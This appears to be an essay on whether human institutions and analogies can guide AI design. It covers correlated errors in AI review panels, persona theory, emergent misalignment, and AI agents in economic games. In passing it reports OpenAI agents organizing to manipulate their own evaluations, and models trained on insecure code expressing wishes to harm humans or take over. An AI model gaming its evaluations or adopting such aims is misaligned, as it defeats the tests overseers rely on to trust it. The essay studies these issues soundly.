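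Bartha agrees about Galileo but replies that people often reason by analogy before anyone knows of such a fact. Some nineteenth-century physicists suspected that atoms give off light somewhat as a tuning fork gives off sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was what they hoped to find out. The idea failed, but it was reasonable to try.

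Norton's demand for a fact that covers both sides of an analogy is still useful when someone wants to model AI on people. For example, "punishment deters" is a fact about creatures that dislike punishment and expect to be around to suffer it, so a designer who relies on it would have to show that an AI system meets both conditions.

### Worth testing, or probably true

An analogy can show that an idea deserves a test, or that it is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two because many good analogies do only the first. In 1749, for example, Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path, noise and sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to see whether they would attract lightning too.

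Pharmacologists routinely work this way. In 1934 the researcher Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that only morphine was known to have. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people proved him right, and the drug, meperidine, came into use. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but they would not have justified using the drug without them.

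In his 2008 essay *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that neural networks would become intelligent because they resembled the brain. He asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain, and wrote that they resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. A reader replied that an analogy is useful as a "guess generator", so flapping wings would have been a good thing to try when designing a flying machine. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI systems, so the analogy with the brain did produce a very good guess. But Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance could not show that neural networks would work. Researchers learned that they did by building larger and larger networks and measuring what they could do.

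People who argue about human models for AI often misunderstand whether a proposal is a suggestion to test an idea or a prediction that it will work. Someone who suggests that groups of AI agents should have separate branches of government, as Madison's republic did, may mean only that a laboratory should try it. A critic might reply that machines have no ambition to defend an office. That is a reason to doubt that the plan will succeed, but the critic could still support trying it.

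### The Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about how far history could guide predictions about AI. Hanson brought up Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a small AI project that improved itself should be any more likely to take over the world.

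Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He had argued for some time that things can look alike without sharing anything else, and that people should ask how a thing works inside instead of what it resembles. A computer chip, for example, can add because its maker understood addition, and would add equally well if nobody had made an abacus.

Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that it should be judged by whether it keeps the ones relevant to its purpose. Predicting how hard a hammer will strike requires knowing its length and the mass of its head. Knowing that it is long and conducts electricity is enough to see that nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm. If a hammer and a mask have the same texture and colours, the likeness is superficial to someone packing a toolbox but matters to someone decorating a wall. Hanson thought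 that economists who study growth and innovation had already developed suitable concepts for thinking about AI, and that these concepts made the arrival of humans, farming and industry relevant precedents.

The next day Yudkowsky asked where such concepts come from, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock: noting that other people who drank it died, and working out from the chemistry that the poison will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. Someone could use the second method without ever having heard of a poisoning. Yudkowsky also found a gap in one of Hanson's examples. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, but a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still a nuisance to carry. People see this because they picture themselves packing the pin.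 Yudkowsky concluded that a picture of causes had been guiding the choice of concepts all along. He added that anyone who groups self-improving AI under a single word with the human brain, agriculture and industry has almost completed the argument just by choosing the word.

Hanson answered that his concepts were not an arbitrary grouping, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many different systems. Yudkowsky doubted that such a record would apply widely enough. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character says that past cases of one process are no guide to another with very different internal causes. The character is referring to the ancient argument that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake.

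By the end, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that things should be compared by the features that matter to the conclusion. They disagreed about what justifies a claim to have found those features. Hanson thought it was enough that a concept had explained many varied cases, while Yudkowsky wanted an account of how the new thing works.

Hanson's standard works when new cases come from roughly the same range as old ones. An insurer can predict how many drivers will crash next year without understanding any particular crash, but past figures are no longer a reliable guide once software does the driving. A superintelligence would fall outside the range of every past case, which favours Yudkowsky's standard. However, causal accounts of machines that nobody has built are easy to get wrong, as his low opinion of neural networks shows. Researchers can observe today's AI agents over thousands of trials,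 and a good record of their behaviour may be more useful than a plausible causal explanation.

### Five conditions

A designer who wants only to try out a human arrangement on AI systems can use Bartha's lenient test. Relying on the arrangement to keep people safe takes more. The philosophers' standards, together with the differences between people and machines that critics point to, suggest five conditions:

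1. People know why the human arrangement works.
2. The AI systems have the features that it depends on.
3. It does more than make up for human limits.
4. People can test it on AI systems before they rely on it.
5. It keeps working when one side is far more powerful than the other.

Bartha requires a known connection within the source of an analogy, which here means knowing why a human arrangement works. Nobody fully understands the old institutions that Hayek defended, so they do not meet this condition. That does little harm among people, because each generation resembles the last in most of the ways that could matter, but AI systems do not resemble earlier generations that closely.

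When people know why an arrangement works for humans, they can check whether the same reason applies to the machine. According to the detached lever argument, raising a machine with kindness fails this check unless the machine has something like a child's brain. Bail may fail it too. A court may release a defendant who has deposited money because the defendant wants the money back and can be in only one place at a time, but an AI agent may own nothing and be able to run on a computer in another country. Unlike Galileo, who could not change the moon, engineers can change the machine they are reasoning about. If they gave each agent a deposit to lose and prevented it from copying itself, bail might begin to make sense. Failing this condition can therefore be a reason to redesign the AI system instead of abandoning the arrangement.

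Human arrangements often serve several purposes, only some of which come from human limits. Airlines, for example, put two pilots in the cockpit partly because one may fall ill, a problem that a spare computer would solve. But the pilots also catch each other's errors, and errors are not unique to humans. A designer has to separate these purposes before deciding which parts of an arrangement to keep.

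Testing is valuable because the other checks cover only what someone has thought of. Medical researchers give new drugs to animals partly to discover reactions that no theory predicted. A test can also make up for some ignorance of causes, as it did for Franklin. To be informative, it has to compare similar AI systems with and without the arrangement. People must also be able to repair any damage from a failure, and the systems must behave as they would outside the test. The last condition is already hard to guarantee, since agents at OpenAI organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

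People can safely test only systems they can still control, which limits what even a perfect test can show. An arrangement that works well among near-equals may fail when one side is far more capable. Peer review, for instance, depends on reviewers being able to follow the paper. The best available evidence would come from deliberately widening the gap in ability, for example by having weaker programs check stronger ones, and measuring how quickly the results get worse. A slow, steady decline would be more reassuring than a sudden one, though neither would establish what happens far beyond the measured range.

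Not every use of a human example has to satisfy all five conditions. Someone organizing a few coding agents that are no more capable than their supervisors can ignore the gap in power. The standard is also lower for historical warnings, because a danger only has to be plausible to justify a precaution that is easy to take.

### A worked example: independent review

Suppose an editor sends a scientific paper with a serious fault to three reviewers, each of whom misses 10% of such faults. The chance that all three miss it depends heavily on whether they tend to miss the same faults. In the middle row of the table, the reviewers react identically to half of all faults and independently to the other half.

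| The reviewers' errors | Chance that all three miss a fault | Missed per 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 1 |
| Shared in half of cases | (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0.1%) = 5.05% | about 50 |
| Identical | 10% | 100 |

Extra reviewers would hardly help in the middle row. Ten reviewers would still miss 5% of faults, because the additional seven help only with the half in which errors are independent.

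Suppose an editor replaces three human reviewers, who each miss 10% of faults, with three copies of one AI model that misses faults at the same rate. If the copies make identical errors, the chance that all three miss a fault rises from at best 0.1% to 10%. Most of the five conditions hold for this analogy. Independent review is known to work because the probabilities of independent errors multiply. This applies to people, programs and smoke alarms alike, so it fits Norton's idea of a fact of analogy very well. Review is more than a workaround for human limitations, since machines make mistakes too. An editor can test it by planting faults in papers and counting how many get through. There is also no gap in power as long as the author is about as capable as the reviewers.

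This case fails the second condition, that the AI systems have the features the arrangement depends on. Peer review depends on reviewers making different mistakes, but the copies make the same ones. They might still produce three differently worded reports, so an editor who judged the process by its resemblance to human peer review would not notice the problem.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the checkers accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

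*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checkers each err 10% of the time, the chance that both err on the same case is 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, compared with 1% if the checkers are independent. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, the chance is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the worse checker makes every mistake that the better one makes.

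*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) emphasizes that knowing how each pair of reviewers behaves is not enough to work out how three will behave together. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 in every pair, the chance that all three miss a fault could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, so an editor would have to measure it directly.

### How independent AI reviewers are in practice

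An editor would more realistically use models from different companies than three copies of one model, but their errors are correlated too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine judges with that correlation provide as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above about 2.6.

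When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Panels of people did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by Kohli's estimate. This comparison favors the people, because their own majority defined the right answer. But the models again had only about two effective votes on a different task with fixed right answers, so disagreement with human taste doesn't fully explain their lack of independence.

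Forecasting shows a similar difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority was sometimes wrong when another model had the correct answer.

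Human reviewers are not fully independent either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases, and at least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the human programs' shared failures to similar causes, and also to common habits of design and reasoning.

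Yet redundancy still helped. A single AI-written program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. An arrangement can thus help even when the condition it depends on only partly holds. But it would be a mistake to rely on it to cut failures to 0.1% of a single program's, as it would if the programs failed independently.

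Choosing models from different families does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models for signs of whether each treated a claim as true. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Using better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. But these models make fewer errors in total, which lowers the number of errors they all share.

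Overlap also varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all the models tested failed together on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. An editor therefore can't apply a figure from one field to another.

Using reviewers that work by different methods is a more promising way to reduce shared errors than using models from different companies. A program that reruns a paper's calculations will not be misled by a persuasive paragraph, and a human specialist may catch what several language models overlook. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would restore much independence. If such panels halved the average correlation between judges, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

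Some shared errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Planting faults in papers catches some of those, but people can plant only faults they understand. A panel's score on such faults would be little evidence of how it would handle a paper by a much more capable author, whose mistakes or deceptions might be too subtle for anyone to have thought of planting.

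## How human-like current AI systems are

Three copies of one model make a poor review panel because their errors are not independent. Most human institutions also depend on human traits that their rules don't mention. A court works better if its judge would be ashamed to take a bribe, and a fine deters an owner who expects to still be there when it is due. Whether AI systems have anything like these traits depends largely on how companies train them.

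### From human text to a character

Language models learn to predict text in a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that a model can't do this well without learning to simulate people. In one example story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

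Post-training then rewards the answers that people approve of. On this theory, this training mostly picks one character, the helpful Assistant, from the many the model can already play, and refines it. That would explain odd behaviour that training for helpfulness could hardly have produced. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a common goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover.

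Evidence from inside the models also supports this theory. Some patterns of internal activity appear when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and when researchers strengthen those patterns, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find such reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the theory seem better supported than it is.

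The theory allows that something quite unlike the character may be playing it, like the actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. At the other extreme, the model might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. One observation favours this second view. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if the request came from a file of computer code instead of answering it, which is what a plain text predictor would do. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the question.

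Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on tasks such as programming problems. Programs have learned chess and Go this way from a random start, without seeing any human games, so their skill does not come from human characters. More of this training gives a language model more opportunity to develop aims that no character in its training text had. Marks and colleagues think this may happen, but their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their theory was no less useful during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

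*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to test how well models predicted each response before and after post-training. Post-training nearly always made the predictions worse. Training for reasoning had the largest average effect, at 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for training to follow instructions. Psychologists would call both effects small. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

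Becoming less human-like doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and people often give wrong ones, so part of what it removes is probably human error. A model can stop falling for trick questions without losing any trait that a court needs. The averages can't show whether the training also removes anything like shame or loyalty.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a more direct test: training models on human feedback and on tasks that reward only completion, in both orders. The experiment would also measure how much human feedback it takes to undo habits a model picked up from the tasks.

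### Centaur and its critics

Post-training can also push a model towards human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues created Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 10.7 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants had chosen between slot machines, for example, or predicted the weather from tarot cards.

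The researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. The test scores imply that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular task and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its extra training included no tasks of that type.

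Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by thinking the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to output the letter J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialized models on all four tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of its advantage to patterns in each person's earlier choices. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur's predictions were best with the true instructions, so it does make some use of the task.

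Centaur also lacks human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics point to its superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall far more digits than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks and found that its extra training still improved its predictions, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence that Centaur did more than memorize the experiments it was trained on, but it could still be reaching human answers through processes unlike those people use. That would be a problem for anyone who used such a model in place of people when designing an institution. Institutions face their hardest tests in unusual conditions, such as a bank run, and a model trained on people's ordinary behavior may not predict when they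 would panic.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although nothing in the training mentioned either. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

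According to the persona theory, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a careless or malicious person. Training on the same code does not have this effect if the user openly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

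*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that steers the model towards misalignment. In the original training text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting a single pattern in misaligned models restored nearly normal behavior. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

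*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the change in character after narrow training was broad but uneven across test questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

In these results, models' traits appear to come in bundles, as people's do. Someone who cheats customers, for example, is more likely than most to cheat on taxes. But one bad habit appears to change a model's character more than it would a person's. A bookkeeper who learns a bad habit at work doesn't develop an ambition to rule the world. Professions can license a person once and rely on character changing slowly, but an AI agent's licence would have to lapse whenever someone retrained it, even if the new training covered only a programming style.

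### Fairness, cooperation and punishment

Many human rules survive because people will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists study this with a public goods game. In one version, each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. People usually start by giving about half, then give less as the game goes on. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, contributions rose when players could pay to fine one another.

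In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of AI agents play this game and several others, using 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the first round of the public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data gave about as much as people do. By the last round none of them did, and seven were giving more than at the start. The option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, by up to 53% of the points available, so copying the fines from the human experiment would have made cooperation worse in those four. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

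Trivial details of the prompt also changed the results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, swapping the order of the two actions cut one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. Telling another model to reason step by step cut its rate by 99 points.

The leading models are far more capable than these, and one result suggests that they might behave differently. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned a fixed 40 points, so it made sense to reject any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models used 40 as its cutoff, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. If other reasoning models behave similarly, incentives may govern them more reliably than appeals to fairness, but this evidence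 comes from one small model.

*Outraged AI* (2025) gave people and models a chance to punish someone who had divided 30 points unfairly. Punishing wiped out the offender's earnings and took up to nine of the punisher's own ten points. The study reports that the models put emotion ahead of the points they would lose.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models, one before post-training and one after, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale can lie about a product's quality, and over 20 rounds the buyer learns how far to trust the seller. The models without post-training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, where no reputation can form, the post-trained models predicted better about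 four times as often as the models without post-training.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that training for approval teaches a model how people ought to behave. Those norms predict simple one-off choices fairly well, but they are a poor guide to long relationships, where people retaliate and remember who cheated them. The experiment measured how well models predict people, so it doesn't show that post-trained models would themselves be slow to retaliate. But it suggests that an assistant could give poor advice on how people will respond to a new rule after living under it for a while.

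### Copies, versions and identity

Even a model that matched people in every experiment would be an odd member of a human institution. These are the differences that matter most:

| Difference from people | Arrangements that it undermines |
|---|---|
| An operator can run thousands of copies at once | One vote per person; limits on how many posts one person may hold |
| An operator can delete or replace an agent cheaply | Dismissal, prison and other penalties that threaten a person's future |
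| An agent may keep no memory between tasks | Reprimands, gratitude and grudges |
| Retraining can change an agent's character | Licences, oaths and references |
| Copies of one model tend to make the same errors | Juries, second opinions and peer review |

A court that wanted to punish an AI agent would first have to decide whether the offender was the running copy, the Assistant character, or the model file that thousands of other copies also use. The character can drift even without retraining. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its role as the Assistant. Certain conversations, such as emotional ones, moved models away from that role.

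Human fiction also gives models few examples of characters who work alongside many copies of themselves or feel comfortable without a lasting memory. Marks and colleagues therefore suggest adding stories about AIs like this to training data. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to a model's early training led to a better-behaved assistant.

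Bin Tareaf's results show that copies of a model may vary little. One model gave half its points in the first round of the public goods game in nearly all of its 30 runs. A dozen copies of that model could not bring different upbringings to a case the way twelve human jurors would.

Copying also allows some checks that no human institution has had. For example, an auditor could test an AI judge for bias by giving it the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name, and the judge would not remember the earlier hearings.

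### The desire for approval

Byrnes, who wants to build counterparts of human social drives into machines, thinks that much of the dispute about AI risk depends on one of these drives, the desire for approval. In his December 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that people rely on this desire in one another so constantly that they hardly notice it. For example, he thinks that someone saving up for a car usually starts being rewarded at once, by feeling proud of the plan and perhaps telling friends about it, even though they seem to be suffering now for a later reward.

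Byrnes thinks institutions depend on the same desire. He estimates that about 99% of people take pride in following their society's norms and will go to some trouble to shame or punish those who don't. A corrupt police officer therefore has to worry about honest colleagues. Without such people, every enforcer would be a potential traitor, and Byrnes says no society has ever had rules that could survive that. He points out that a deeply corrupt country doesn't become like Switzerland by adopting a good constitution.

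This directly challenges Madison's hope that rival ambitions could make up for a lack of better motives, as well as plans to rely on rivalry among AI systems in the same way. But Byrnes's figure of 99% is only a guess, and the desire for approval enforces bad norms as readily as good ones. In many police forces, for example, honest officers are the ones who have to worry about their colleagues.

Whether future AI will have this desire depends, Byrnes argues, on how people build it:

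- Language models imitate people, so they already behave to some extent as if they wanted approval. Pessimists call this behaviour fake or fragile, and Byrnes does not take a side.
- Systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning will lack the desire unless programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Secretly rewarding a robot whenever someone sees it follow a rule would teach it to want people to notice its obedience.
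- Idealized agents that maximize a fixed quantity could not have it at all, as far as Byrnes can tell.

Byrnes expects powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning and to be ruthless by default. One reader of his essay doubted that a machine would be safe even if it wanted approval. People can't edit their own minds and find it hard to fool everyone around them for long, but a superintelligence might do both to get more approval. Byrnes shares this worry.

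Another reader thought that companies were already building sophisticated systems that aren't ruthless and would probably keep doing so. Byrnes replied that language models get their abilities from imitating people, which can't take them far beyond what people know, and that every method of building a superhuman Go program produces a ruthless maximizer. Language models have since made major discoveries in mathematics, so they have passed the limit he expected. But companies also train these models by trial and error, so the discoveries may not be due to imitation.

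### Whether current models are evidence about later ones

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a LessWrong essay from December 2023, argues that findings like these reveal little about superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as broadly capable as a person. The essay says that fears about such systems came from looking at humans, who make secret plans and fight bitterly over small differences in values. It accepts that language models show no sign of a hidden planner, and concludes that they are a different kind of system. As an analogy, it says that studying gorillas' brains would not help anyone win a debate about moral philosophy with a human.

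On this view, whatever makes language models safe also prevents them from making great discoveries. Engineers will eventually remove that limit, perhaps with a small design change, and still assume their systems are safe because earlier ones were.

The essay's forecast about discoveries has failed, which creates a problem for the rest of its argument. If great discoveries and dangerous planning require the same abilities, today's models have those abilities and are relevant evidence. If today's models can make discoveries without being dangerous planners, the two don't require the same abilities, contrary to the essay's claim. The OpenAI agents that organized to manipulate their own evaluations suggest that current systems do at least some of the planning that the essay described as beyond them.

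Readers made other objections when the essay appeared. One argued that AI systems no smarter than people, but a hundred times faster and cheap to run, could do more safety research in a year than everyone had done so far, so evidence about such systems would be valuable even if it revealed nothing about superintelligence. The same reader estimated a 15% or so chance that AI could automate research while still needing to write out any complicated plan in ordinary language that people could read. Another reader put the chance much higher.

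The critic also thought the title overstated the case, because careful experiments on current models could be informative even if the good behavior of ordinary chatbots was not. The essay's author conceded that the title might be inaccurate but stood by the main point, that later models need not share the limits of today's. Emergent misalignment research uses the kind of experiment the critic had in mind, in which researchers deliberately damage a model and study how the damage spreads.

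Changes from one generation of models to the next may be better evidence about the future than the behaviour of any single model. Binz and colleagues found a widening gap between Qwen models and humans, which is a reason not to assume that later systems will be as human-like as present ones. But this trend reflects how companies choose to train models, and Centaur shows that they can also train them to be more human-like.

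## Whether human forms of organization make AI more capable

An AI agent that doesn't care about its reputation might still do better work as part of a team. Language models overlook their own mistakes, as people do, and each can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so debate and hierarchy might help them for some of the same reasons that they help people. Critics of modeling AI on humans argue that specialists and managers mostly make up for human limits. If so, a language model that has read about nearly every trade may have little use for them.

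### Conversation inside a single model

Evans and colleagues believe that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, and that debate has appeared even inside individual models without anyone putting it there. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote. It examines DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned by trial and error to write out their reasoning before they answer.

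Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to both models and to four models without this training, including the closest relative of each reasoning model. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in the written reasoning: asking a question and answering it, switching to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them.

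After adjustment for length, R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than that of a related model to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. Gemini also divided the reasoning into "voices" with different personalities. It found five in R1's work on one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. When the researchers tested Gemini on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker with two speakers and 69% with four. Gemini can therefore tell real speakers apart fairly well, but it might also find several speakers in text that has only one.

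Counting can't show that conversation improves reasoning, so the researchers also intervened inside a small version of Llama that had learned to imitate R1. They looked for recurring patterns in its internal activity and picked one that appears at words like "Oh!" when they express surprise or realization. In ordinary text, about two-thirds of its appearances are in conversations. They then had the model play Countdown, in which the player must combine some numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles without intervention, 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the pattern, and 23.8% when they suppressed it.

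In a further experiment, a small Qwen model practised Countdown and earned rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to ask itself questions and contradict itself more often. Before practice, the researchers also trained some models on example dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 rounds of practice, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 rounds. A Qwen model trained on neither eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

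This is good evidence that something in these dialogues helps, but weaker evidence that reasoning is social. The study counts phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" as conflicts of perspective, but an accountant checking a spreadsheet alone can think the same thing. Most of the improvement in the Llama experiment also seems specific to the surprise pattern, since strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

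Imitation could explain much of the rest. People usually correct one another out loud and correct themselves silently, so written corrections often take the form of dialogue. A model that benefits from checking its work would then use dialogue because that is the most common form of correction in its training text. Programs that play chess and Go also compare alternatives and abandon bad ones, but without dialogue. A more informative comparison would have included monologues in which a single voice makes mistakes and corrects them, whereas the paper's example monologue goes straight towards its answer.

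But imitation alone doesn't explain why the behaviour increased when only correct answers earned a reward. It must have helped the model reach them. The researchers' statistical analysis also attributes only about a fifth of the gain from the surprise pattern to familiar techniques such as checking results and working backwards, so conversation may have some other benefit. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the models simulate a group or a single mind that simulates one. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that models are rediscovering that sound reasoning is a social process. They want research on teams to guide the design of future AI.

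During the Qwen model's practice, disagreement increased but reconciliation hardly did, and changes of viewpoint became rarer once the model could find answers without them. This behavior looks more like one person trying one idea after another than like a well-run committee.

### One agent against several

If discussion helps inside one model, several separate agents might do even better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

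They compared a lone agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In another they talked as equals, in a third a lead agent handed out and checked the work, and the last mixed the two. The outcome depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change compared with a lone agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a lead agent |
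| Browsing the web for information | 9.2% better when agents talked as equals |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the team |

These are relative changes, so a team that completed 36 tasks where a lone agent completed 20 would be 80% better. A financial question often splits into parts, such as one company's sales and another's debts, that agents can look up at the same time. A plan is harder to divide because each step limits the ones after it. A lone agent can see the whole history of its work, but a team has to summarize that history in messages and loses some of it. Departments of AI agents that send one another memos do seem to recreate a human bottleneck, as critics of human models would expect.

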